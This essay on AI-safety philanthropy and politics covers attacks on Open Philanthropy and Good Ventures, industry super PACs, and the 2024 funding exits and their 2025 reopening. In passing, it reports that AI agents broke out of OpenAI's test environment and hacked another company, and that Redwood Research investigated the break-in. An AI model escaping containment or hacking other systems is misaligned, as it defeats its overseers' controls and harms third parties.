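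In August 2025 the campaign gained an electoral arm, a super PAC called Leading the Future, whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* puts its size at launch at $100 million; the article comes from the Center for AI Safety, which is itself an Open Philanthropy grantee and had reason to warn about the super PAC. The committee's leaders said they faced "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

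A sister group, Build American AI, made the same case in the press. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article in which the group's director complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", a mocking term for the belief that AI will end in catastrophe. The Post also relayed a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claiming that a donor network centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. Probably not all of that went to AI, since tallies of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants come to about $800 million from 2017 to 2025. The total must include money from many other donors or, more likely, large grants to causes such as global health.

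In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had questioned its restructuring plan, including Encode and The Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the nonprofits, and both groups denied that he funded them. A subpoena means legal bills for a small organisation even if it has nothing to hide. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said that insurers also refused to cover the group afterwards. The subpoenas also sought information about funders, which gave donors who valued privacy a reason to avoid groups that might be subpoenaed next.

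The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, returned to Horizon, apparently in the autumn of 2025. The concern in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* was that fellows supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, whereas earlier critics had worried that they distracted Congress from present harms. The limits were popular with both effective altruists and many national security conservatives. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying such chips. His office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, so the link remains unconfirmed. By the paper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited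 some. Horizon answered, as it had in 2023, that it took no policy positions and that host offices directed the fellows' work.

Five months after Open Philanthropy changed its name, the Washington Examiner returned to CSET in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It had obtained records showing that Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan later helped design the chip export limits, which Anthropic also favoured. The records are less damaging than the headline, because although Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll, the federal government reimbursed it every month, so in this case the donor was not paying for an official. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

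### The White House against effective altruism

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI czar, brought the accusation into the White House. The Dossier, a Substack publication hostile to AI regulation, had reported that staff of the Center for AI Safety founded Humans First, a group that presented AI safety to conservatives. Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" in a post that The Dossier said drew over 21 million views, and Musk called the findings troubling. The Dossier claimed that the people behind Humans First then withdrew further from public view. The publication had an interest in promoting its story and selling subscriptions, but the harm it describes is believable, because a group that needs conservatives' trust can lose it if they learn of a connection the group had not publicized.

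The attacks became much broader in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed in July that AI agents had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company. An Anthropic employee resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes posts in which he predicted that the people behind the warnings would turn out to be working for others who did not have America's interests at heart.

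The Defense Department joined in with the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Peter Singer, the philosopher whose ideas helped inspire the movement, wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first took it for satire. A White House memo then attacked the movement as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, according to Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), which relied on a report by Axios. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) adds that the memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", and that Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules.

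The donors' critics had by now partly reversed their accusation. In 2024, Cruz portrayed Moskovitz's money as a tool that AI companies used to protect themselves from competition. Leading the Future and the White House later portrayed it as part of a movement that wanted to hold AI companies back. Both accounts could still blame Anthropic, but a donor could hardly have changed its grants in a way that satisfied both sets of critics.

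The possible penalties had also become much more serious than bad press. In September 2026, senators wrote to the Treasury about press reports that officials were planning to use tax enforcement against left-leaning nonprofits and perhaps revoke their tax exemptions. Their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), mentions the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center among the reported targets, but its account of those reports names no AI safety donor. A donor who had given heavily to defeat Trump, as Moskovitz did in 2016, might still reasonably wonder who would be next, and Moskovitz has said that he feared political retribution.

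### Effects on grants

Neither Politico nor the Examiner reported that a donor had cancelled a grant because of the criticism. The closest example is a suggestion that press coverage scared donors away from the Center for AI Policy. Horizon, which received more hostile attention than almost any other grantee, seems to have kept its funders. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Examiner, about four times what Open Philanthropy had spent on the first class of fellows. Some or all of that money may have come before Bordelon's article. But Horizon was still placing fellows two years later, and total funding for AI safety rose in both 2024 and 2025.

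These totals can miss a chilling effect on new applicants. Horizon was an established programme with well-placed alumni, and dropping it after a critical article would have looked like an admission of fault. Donors have no such reason to stand by a new organisation asking for its first grant in Washington. If program officers turned such proposals away, there would be no cancelled grant for a reporter to find.

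Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources, and the Chronicle listed two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. He also said Horizon's policy was to refuse money from anyone who appeared to want specific policy outcomes. He had always planned to have several funders, so the criticism may only have made that plan urgent. The Examiner later found that millions of dollars more had reached Horizon through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds. These funds let rich people give without having their names attached to the grant.

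The best-documented change by a donor came in 2025, when Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The Examiner wrote that he did so to avoid the appearance of conflicts of interest. By moving the stake, he gave legal effect to what he had promised Politico in 2023 and answered the charge that he stood to profit personally.

In September 2026 a Substack author, Kevin Bass, claimed that Anthropic's rising value was enriching the foundation that helps fund METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the company's models for dangerous capabilities. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had nearly five million views and stated that Protos had not checked the claims. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models for testing. Moskovitz replied that the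 Anthropic shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Berger added that Coefficient Giving itself had not received them.

Both replies can be true without refuting Bass's point, because a foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when the company does well. Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Good Ventures reported total assets of $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing. Bass's claims don't show that METR softened an evaluation, but the financial tie is large enough that careful donors and grantees would want to explain it before someone else does.

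The attacks also brought in money. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation that campaigns for AI safety rules and is connected to three political committees, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's election spending. Anthropic had given $20 million, so up to $60 million came from others. The organisers had an incentive to publicise their momentum, but the amount suggests that some donors responded to political attacks by spending more on politics. A 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to disclose its donors to the public, which makes it attractive to people who support the work but fear publicity.

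### When AI companies asked for a slower pace

In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development. In September Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Three years earlier, Bordelon's sources had dismissed much milder proposals, such as licences for AI developers, as a response to science fiction. By the autumn of 2026, donors had less reason than in 2023 to worry that a grant for such work would make them look alarmist or damage their relations with AI companies.

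Polls also showed public concern about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who wants AI development to slow down, collected several in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Nearly 8 in 10 Americans in one poll favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In another, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, though AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. Mowshowitz called the shift in opinion dramatic but doubted that it would look as large after adjusting for how prominent the issue is in people's minds. Nate Soares, who has campaigned for years against building superhuman AI, described a meeting in Washington that began with one member of Congress and grew as about six came through with questions.

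The same position had become riskier to hold with the administration. The Defense Department's slogan and the White House memo came after the companies' endorsements, and officials treated calls for a slower pace as a threat to American leadership. Company support also revived the oldest accusation against these donors. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares and funds advocacy that Anthropic endorses looks more like it is acting for the company than it did when the company opposed that advocacy or was silent. Bass published his post two days after Amodei's essay.

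Funders have said little in public about how they weigh this. Protos quotes replies from Moskovitz and Berger about who owned the shares, but neither man mentioned whether advocacy for a slowdown had become easier to fund. Coefficient Giving continued to support work that could embarrass a powerful company. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. But Redwood does technical research, and OpenAI published its own report on the incident alongside Redwood's, so the grant is little evidence of Coefficient's willingness to fund political campaigns.

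Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave the most open response. He told AFP that some of the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain them rather than a reason to retreat. Attendance at a conference in New York that October encouraged him. However, Robinson's job is to promote the movement, and he does not decide what Good Ventures funds.

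## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 and reopened in 2025

Donors had seldom publicly dropped a grantee over press criticism, but in June 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work at once. In a statement, *An update from Good Ventures*, it announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. It was not closing any entire programme and expected to keep increasing its giving in the areas it already supported. It had told the affected grantees beforehand.

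Good Ventures wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Berger, who shared the statement on the EA Forum on 14 June, apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. An anonymous forum user, who claimed to have spoken to people in direct contact with Open Philanthropy's leaders, suspected that some of those leaders had also wanted to drop the areas. Berger replied to the comment but didn't address this suspicion, which remains unconfirmed.

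### What 5% amounts to

The exits came to less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures gave $575 million in 2023, 5% of which is about $29 million. That is a rough ceiling, because Good Ventures did not say which year it meant or how far below 5% the total fell. If AI safety had counted as one focus area, with the roughly $46 million in the LessWrong tally for 2023, the exits within it would have come to less than $4.6 million. This only indicates scale, because Open Philanthropy drew its focus areas differently.

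Both percentages cover only money that Good Ventures was already spending, so they leave out any new fields it refused to enter, however promising. They are also a poor guide to how much the exits hurt the organisations that lost money. A group with a $2 million budget that got 80% of it from Good Ventures would lose $1.6 million, which is less than 0.3% of what Good Ventures gave in 2023.

### Which areas it left

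Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published a list of the areas that lost funding. Forum users asked for one, partly so that other donors could see where support had been withdrawn. Moskovitz declined to detail specific decisions because he thought critics would use any extra information to attack him. Outsiders have to rely on scattered remarks, some much more reliable than others.

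The most certain case is digital minds research, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Berger wrote in his post that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the field but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Good Ventures was therefore declining to enter the field rather than leaving it. But in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a contributor from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thought it had also lost significant funding for work on digital sentience because of the change, though they acknowledged that this was speculative.

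The same contributor reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects. Moskovitz's comments support this, since he cited insect welfare as a cause he had long thought about without coming to believe in.

There is good evidence of a restriction on funding for right-of-centre AI policy work, but little evidence of how far it extended. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy was averse to anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". One reply, apparently from Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, read in full "This is false". Habryka complained that a flat denial from someone so senior gave him nothing to respond to.

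Other participants looked for examples. One pointed to three grants for immigration policy work at the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and to a 2021 grant for criminal justice reform to an arm of the American Conservative Union. Neither example involved AI, and the second was three years old by the time of the exits. Another participant asked an OpenAI model to find right-leaning recipients in a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, and it apparently found none. But when asked for left-leaning recipients, the model seems to have included work on animals and global health, so its political classifications were not very reliable.

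Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, addressed this on the forum in *lukeprog's quick takes*, apparently in late 2024. He wrote that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and very different from what Habryka had described. Another user asked which kinds he meant, but the thread shows no answer.

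Muehlhauser also noted that Good Ventures funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships, so the restriction probably concerned conservative advocacy groups, not contact with conservatives in general. He gave no date for the restriction, so it may predate the June announcement.

No official statement names the rationality community, but Moskovitz came close to confirming that he had excluded it. When Habryka objected to "a complete blacklist of a whole community", Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know everyone in that community and had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust it by default. He suggested that rationalists who wanted freedom to act as they chose should find donors who shared more of their outlook. Habryka has a stake in how people describe the policy because his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had lost its funding, but Moskovitz's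 reply mostly supports his account.

There is less evidence that Good Ventures stopped funding macrostrategy, research on the largest questions about humanity's long-term future. The evidence is mainly Berger's announcement a year later that Good Ventures had become open to considering more of it. A forum user who knew mainly about the animal areas also listed gene editing among the areas dropped, but did not know whether that included gene editing for humans, such as work against malaria.

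### How the rule worked

Good Ventures would not fund proposals in the excluded areas, however strong they were. Program officers could no longer get an unusual one of these funded by persuading senior staff that it was worth the risk, and could only offer it to another donor. Good Ventures wrote that the exits did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

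Moskovitz wrote that he had first tried to be more selective, taking "a scalpel" to the problem, but that his impressions when a grant was made had not matched the later outcomes well enough for this to work. He also didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff. Habryka asked him to let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone's work reduced AI risk, or to evaluate it himself if he had time. Moskovitz replied that lack of time was the problem.

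A category rule saves time because sorting a proposal takes far less effort than assessing it. It works worst when a category contains both very good and very bad projects, since it treats them alike. Habryka thought his own community contained both. He credited the community with attracting other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin, to causes that Moskovitz also cared about.

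Some exclusions were also easier for applicants to avoid than others. A researcher could drop a project on digital minds and apply with a different one. The rationality exclusion seems to have applied to people and institutions, so an organisation that runs LessWrong probably couldn't easily avoid it by proposing ordinary AI safety research.

Projects outside the excluded areas faced a milder restriction. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited time and energy. Staff could therefore turn down an unusual project in a permitted field even if they would have recommended it a year earlier, and the applicant might never learn why.

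### The effect on Open Philanthropy's staff

A forum user asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective. Berger replied that staff had never been able to decide alone, and that he and they would now face "somewhat more constraints". Habryka thought this greatly understated the change, which he called a "huge shift". He predicted that staff, if surveyed, would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but considered "huge" a judgement call.

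Habryka and Berger disagreed less than they seemed to, because both agreed that staff had lost some of their best options. The rest of the disagreement depends on how good the excluded grants were. If, for illustration, those grants made up 5% of the money and did three times as much good per dollar as everything else, they would account for about 14% of the good that Good Ventures' money did, and losing them would feel like much more than a 5% cut. If they were no better than average, Berger's description would be fair. Habryka was likely to rate the excluded grants highly because his organisation had lost its own, while Berger had reason to reassure grantees without criticising his main donor.

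Moskovitz acknowledged that, for the moment, staff could no longer fund everything they thought best, because they had few other donors to send the grants to. He also told Habryka that, as far as he knew, Open Philanthropy hadn't fired anyone over the change, and that many of its staff definitely agreed with Habryka rather than with him.

So how much the staff lost depended on whether they could find the money elsewhere. The anonymous user who suspected Open Philanthropy's leaders was also fairly confident that staff had heard "we are not doing XYZ anymore", which would have discouraged them from looking. Berger disagreed, and said Open Philanthropy was willing to fund the areas if another donor wanted to pay. By late 2024, according to Muehlhauser, it was advising more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. Over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars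 of their money, some to organisations Good Ventures had stopped funding. But those donors declined most of its recommendations.

Habryka considered these sums too small to make much difference. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team, and Habryka conceded that the figure could be substantially lower for AI policy.

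Later figures suggest that 95% may have been too high. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger reported that the money it directed from other donors had more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million, so the 2024 figure was probably no more than about $100 million. If it was close to that, and Good Ventures gave about $600 million, as Habryka assumed, other donors supplied roughly a seventh of the total. Habryka may still be right, because he wanted to count only money that the donors would not have given without Open Philanthropy's advice.

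The exits also made rejections harder to interpret. Habryka argued that when Open Philanthropy turned down a project in earlier years, outsiders could roughly assume that most of its staff did not think it was better than the projects they were recommending. After June 2024, he said, a rejection might mean only that Good Ventures was unwilling to pay. Muehlhauser replied that the old assumption had never been sound, because staff often disagreed about which grants to recommend and never decided by majority vote. Habryka insisted other staff had told him otherwise as late as 2023. On either account, a small donor who took a rejection in 2025 as a sign of poor quality could easily have been mistaken.

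### The chilling effect and the 2025 podcast

In *Bandwidth rules everything around me*, an April 2025 podcast by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said that even a good project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, rather than just low, because staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

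The hosts warned listeners that the episode was "pretty one sided", and wrote that neither they nor Habryka were happy about that. Open Philanthropy had declined their invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which they linked to and read out at the end. Habryka's objections to Open Philanthropy went well beyond this rule. In the comments on the podcast, he wrote that he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world was bad, even without the constraints that Good Ventures had imposed.

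Some of what Habryka described is nonetheless consistent with public statements by Berger and Moskovitz. Berger had announced a higher bar for grants that would take up Good Ventures' time, and a project whose risk is unclear takes more time to defend than a plainly safe one. Moskovitz had said he lacked the time to evaluate Lightcone himself. Habryka's claim that only obviously safe projects could pass is weaker. Horizon seems to have kept its funders through years of hostile coverage, and Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that Good Ventures would still be funding "a lot of weird things". The standard Habryka described may have applied mainly to new or marginal proposals.

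In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz had already accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He wrote that he hadn't been aiming for one and would try to mitigate it if he could. He has since deleted his forum account and his comments appear as anonymous, but the context identifies him. His admission shows that he found the claim credible, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because he did not work in Open Philanthropy's office and said he was relying on Habryka's reading of what its staff felt and believed.

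Habryka later described one way such an effect could bias the staff's research. Open Philanthropy can't sustain prolonged disagreement with its main donor, so he expected its estimates to become less accurate wherever Good Ventures had strong opinions related to reputation. On this view, program officers would gradually come to believe the excluded work was less valuable, without anyone telling them to. Outsiders could hardly detect this bias, because honest doubts about the same projects would produce similar estimates.

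He also suspected that people who publicly criticised Good Ventures or Moskovitz would find it harder to get a grant. Muehlhauser posted a list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies. The list included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser acknowledged the mistake after Habryka asked about one of them. Even a correct list would only have shown that grantees felt free to criticise AI companies, which is much safer than criticising their own donor.

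Any chilling effect on right-of-centre AI policy work is difficult to measure. Muehlhauser argued that Good Ventures' reluctance to fund this work made little practical difference, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for it. He thought there were too few good projects. Habryka answered that people who expect a rejection don't start organisations, and that Open Philanthropy never met many of those who could do the work.

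Muehlhauser attributed the lack of right-of-centre applicants to the fact that most people in AI policy, and their networks, were left of centre. A chilling effect would also produce a lack of applicants, but his team had been searching for right-of-centre projects for years, which suggests that the shortage began before the 2024 exits. Good Ventures' restrictions could have made it worse, but they are unlikely to have caused it.

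### The reopening of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger commented under his original post that Good Ventures was now open to supporting digital minds research that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, though for now only case by case. Berger hoped to develop clearer guidelines later. He didn't think this was "a huge update", given how much Open Philanthropy was now working with other donors.

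He made the change quietly, and someone reposted his comment 12 days later because they thought some people had missed it. An applicant who had given up on Good Ventures in 2024 had no particular reason to check an old discussion with more than 140 comments, so the rule could easily have kept deterring people after it ended.

For policy and macrostrategy, the update partly reversed the 2024 approach. Good Ventures had adopted broad categories because judging projects individually took too much of Moskovitz's time, and it was now willing to judge some individually again. Berger's phrase "a wider range" also implies, as Muehlhauser had maintained, that Good Ventures had never completely ruled out funding right-of-centre policy work.

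Berger did not explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind. Digital minds may have become a more respectable subject between June 2024 and October 2025, so that funding work on it would look less strange. *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, a forum post announcing new grants and fellowships, noted that 22 of the 123 pages in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 4 dealt with whether the model might matter morally.

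### What Good Ventures has funded since

Digital minds grants publicly credited to Good Ventures since the reopening are hard to find. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a January 2026 review of the field, reported only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to supporting such work. A newsletter from the same series, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, described two new organisations, Reciprocal Research and Cambridge Digital Minds, but did not link either to Good Ventures funding.

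The most visible funding came through Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. It had launched a digital sentience programme with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures in May 2025, before Good Ventures returned to the field. According to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, Longview wanted to fund much the same work in 2026, but was more interested than before in how society should respond to AI systems that might have moral status. Its *Request for Proposals* offered typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year. Applications closed on 24 July 2026.

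Longview did not say whose money it was offering, so Good Ventures may or may not have contributed. Good Ventures could also have made grants through Coefficient Giving without announcing them. In October 2025 Berger had not yet decided whether to hold a public call for applications, but a donor can start funding a field with a few private grants.

Outsiders know even less about Good Ventures' funding of right-of-centre AI policy work. The clearest later change is that Caleb Watney now leads Coefficient Giving's US policy grantmaking and is building a team to work on AI policy, which Muehlhauser's team used to cover. Watney may choose different grants, but his appointment is not evidence that Good Ventures has funded any particular conservative group.

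The exclusion of rationality community building still seems to apply in 2026. Berger didn't mention it when he listed the areas that Good Ventures was reconsidering. He gave macrostrategy only as an example of the smaller areas, so the omission doesn't prove that the exclusion continued. But neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears to have announced its end, and both had an obvious occasion to do so in October 2025. Reopening macrostrategy may help some individual researchers with ties to the rationality community, if Good Ventures is willing to judge them by what they study.

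A shortage of money is not a plausible reason for keeping the exclusion. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in grants on catastrophic risks in 2026, and it and Good Ventures raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. But Coefficient described people as the biggest constraint on its catastrophic risk work, with each grantmaker responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. At that rate, a small grant that needs a long internal defence still takes up scarce staff time.

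## The reasons Good Ventures gave and the dispute over them

In a June 2024 statement, Good Ventures gave limited time and energy as its reason for leaving some areas. In the forum discussion that followed, Moskovitz also mentioned the movement's reputation, his sense of responsibility for grantees and his fear of political retribution. Readers disagreed about how much each reason had mattered, and some suspected that the official one was a polite substitute for another.

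Moskovitz complained that people kept reducing his views to "PR risk" and asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing. Quoting him has become harder since he deleted his account, because his comments now appear as "anonymous", as do some other people's. Saved copies of his user page from before the deletion confirm that he wrote most of the important comments. The older copy has his comment on reputation as he first wrote it, along with one on intermediaries. A later copy has his remarks on responsibility, insect welfare and politics. A few other comments survive only without his name, but the people replying to them treat the writer as the donor.

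### Limited attention

In its statement, Good Ventures said it wanted to focus on "a more manageable number of strategies" that its leaders felt "more bought in" on and had the time and energy to engage with. The discussion began with time, but Good Ventures also cited conviction.

One forum user asked why research on digital minds would take up more of Good Ventures' time than technical AI safety research, which it was still funding. The user thought "using up limited capacity" sounded like a euphemism, and wondered why Good Ventures didn't admit that it found some of the work unconvincing. The question is fair, because AI safety involved far more money, press coverage and politics than any of the areas Good Ventures dropped, so leaving it would presumably have saved much more time.

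A small area can take nearly as much of a donor's attention as a large one, which partly explains why Good Ventures left the areas it did. Suppose every area takes ten hours of a donor's time each year. A $500,000 area then takes an hour for every $50,000, while a $50 million programme takes an hour for every $5 million. A donor short of time would do well to drop the small areas first, and the ones Good Ventures left were small.

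Moskovitz also wrote that he spent "some energy on ~every cause area", and that this was "a harder expenditure" when he lacked conviction. His example was insect welfare, which competed with work on chickens, cows and pigs. He thought he could still be convinced of its value, but preferred to let "someone who actually feels strongly about that take the wheel". The sums were small, but the number of similar areas within farm animal welfare kept growing.

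Moskovitz blamed himself for letting the list get so long. Good Ventures had granted more than $1.7 billion by August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Good Ventures* entry. He wrote that capital had come to feel "~infinite" and that "we assumed all the other inputs were ~infinite too". He had put off dealing with the problem "until it became too much".

Habryka doubted that the new policy reduced the number of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority, but still could not get a grant. He thought the policy looked more like a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions within the areas Good Ventures still cared about. Moskovitz took this as an accusation of lying, and replied that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to get rid of the areas that were causing problems. Habryka accepted that nobody had lied, but thought the announcement should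 have made the blacklist clearer.

Lack of time was probably a real constraint, but it does not explain why Moskovitz felt he had to pay attention to these particular grants himself. Good Ventures already had Open Philanthropy to save it time. Another participant asked why, if Moskovitz and Tuna could delegate so much of their giving, they couldn't also delegate the headaches. The participant guessed that Open Philanthropy had concentrated on finding the best individual grants and had not taken enough responsibility for how its money changed a field, which left the donors to worry about it. Moskovitz's admission that he did not fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgement fits this guess.

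### Reputation, affirmed and withdrawn

Habryka offered two guesses about the real reasons behind "limited capacity." Moskovitz and Tuna might think the work had little value, and Open Philanthropy might not have the time to persuade them otherwise. Or they might have strong opinions about anything that would hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that "might impose more costs" on them.

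Moskovitz rejected the guess about value, writing that he believed the areas were "all valuable (in expectation anyway)". He called the other guess "basically right" but added that, in his view, the areas "impose costs on the movement/EA brand and not just us personally". Digital minds research, for example, could lead people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

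Moskovitz later withdrew his comment agreeing with Habryka, saying in a note that readers seemed to have "universally misunderstood" what he was agreeing with. The misunderstanding was over the word "or". Moskovitz had read the part about weirdness and costs as going beyond reputation, and he was pleased that someone had made that point. Habryka's later comments convinced him that Habryka had meant only public relations, so he decided he had been wrong to agree. Habryka replied that he "definitely didn't just mean PR risks".

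One reader told Moskovitz that he seemed to have backtracked from citing reputation to citing limited capacity, which were "two pretty different rationales". After Moskovitz explained, the reader accepted that the original comment could mean what he said it did. But the reader still thought it reasonable that people had focused on reputation, since Moskovitz's comments were short and he knew much more about the decision than they did.

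Because Moskovitz withdrew "basically right", it is unfair to quote it as an admission that reputation explained everything. Reputation was still one of the reasons, because he had brought up the movement's brand himself, and a brand is a kind of reputation. His claim that the digital minds example was not about reputation is harder to accept, because the harm he described was that outsiders would misunderstand what AI safety advocates were worried about. Karnofsky had described the same reputational risk in 2016.

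Moskovitz's best short description of the policy may be that it targeted "the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential". Good Ventures could therefore keep funding AI safety, which caused plenty of trouble, because he believed in it, and could keep funding areas he doubted if they caused no trouble. Low conviction is compatible with his statement that the areas it dropped were valuable in expectation, since someone can think a bet is worth making on average without wanting to defend it to strangers.

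The rule is hard to test from outside. Insect welfare had caused little public trouble, so it fits the rule only if "pain" includes the strain on Moskovitz of funding work he wasn't convinced by. He did mean the word to cover more than reputation, but a definition that broad could explain almost any decision to stop funding a cause.

The same argument resumed in April 2025 in the comments on *Bandwidth rules everything around me*, where Habryka presented Moskovitz's concern for his reputation as the cause of the change. A commenter objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly called this an oversimplification. Habryka thought Moskovitz had expressed frustration with particular misreadings while "confirming the broad strokes". The commenter then clarified that Moskovitz had never denied that reputation was a factor, but that the shorthand lost important nuance, mostly in a way that made Moskovitz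 look bad. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether to call reputation the reason or one of several.

A third commenter suggested that Moskovitz cared less about reputation itself than about the time and political influence that a good reputation preserves. This removes much of the apparent contradiction, but the two descriptions still imply different remedies. If the only problem is publicity, a better press office might solve it. But Moskovitz wanted other donors to share the work of "decision making, persuading, defending", and a press office can do only some of that.

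### Responsibility for what the money supports

Moskovitz also had a reason that didn't depend on what other people thought. He wrote that everyone else had framed the debate as one about reputation, while he cared about "where I believe my responsibility lies". He no longer wanted to wake up to "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform", and he would presumably have minded even if nobody could have traced the money to him.

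He did not name the person. In the same discussion he criticised the rationality community's habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea or a person's work on one topic separately from the person's other views. He felt this had become "a kind of purity test" that brought people with fringe opinions "into the fold" if they held at least one true but unpopular view. One participant guessed that he was thinking of a controversial guest at Manifest, a conference recently held at Lightcone's venue, and objected that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz answered that rationalists were the ones making room for such people, even in spaces that were not their own. He wrote that he couldn't control the norms effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

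The Manifest conference alone is unlikely to have caused the decision. Moskovitz said he had disagreed with outcomes many times, and he had already tried to deal with the problem more selectively. The conference may have confirmed an opinion he already held.

Habryka thought Moskovitz had misjudged the community. He wrote that it would listen to someone on one subject despite their offensive views on another, but was "extremely selective" about whom it respected in the long run. He also argued that a working discussion platform will almost always include people its creators find despicable. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable himself, and believed his job was to let readers form their own opinions of them. He considered it a serious choice to spend millions on expanding effective altruism and AI safety while neglecting the institutions where their members could argue and learn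 from one another.

Much of this could be true without obliging Moskovitz to pay. He nearly conceded the point about value when he wrote that he preferred "to leave potential value on the table" and did not want to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). He told Habryka that he had long assumed he would not live up to Habryka's values, and that he was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own".

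For a donor who tries to do as much good as possible, this is a significant concession. If the excluded work was valuable, other people are worse off for the sake of his easier conscience. A more sympathetic participant thought it was healthy for projects to be funded by people who wholeheartedly believed in them, and expected the best of the excluded work to find such donors. But there were few of them in 2024.

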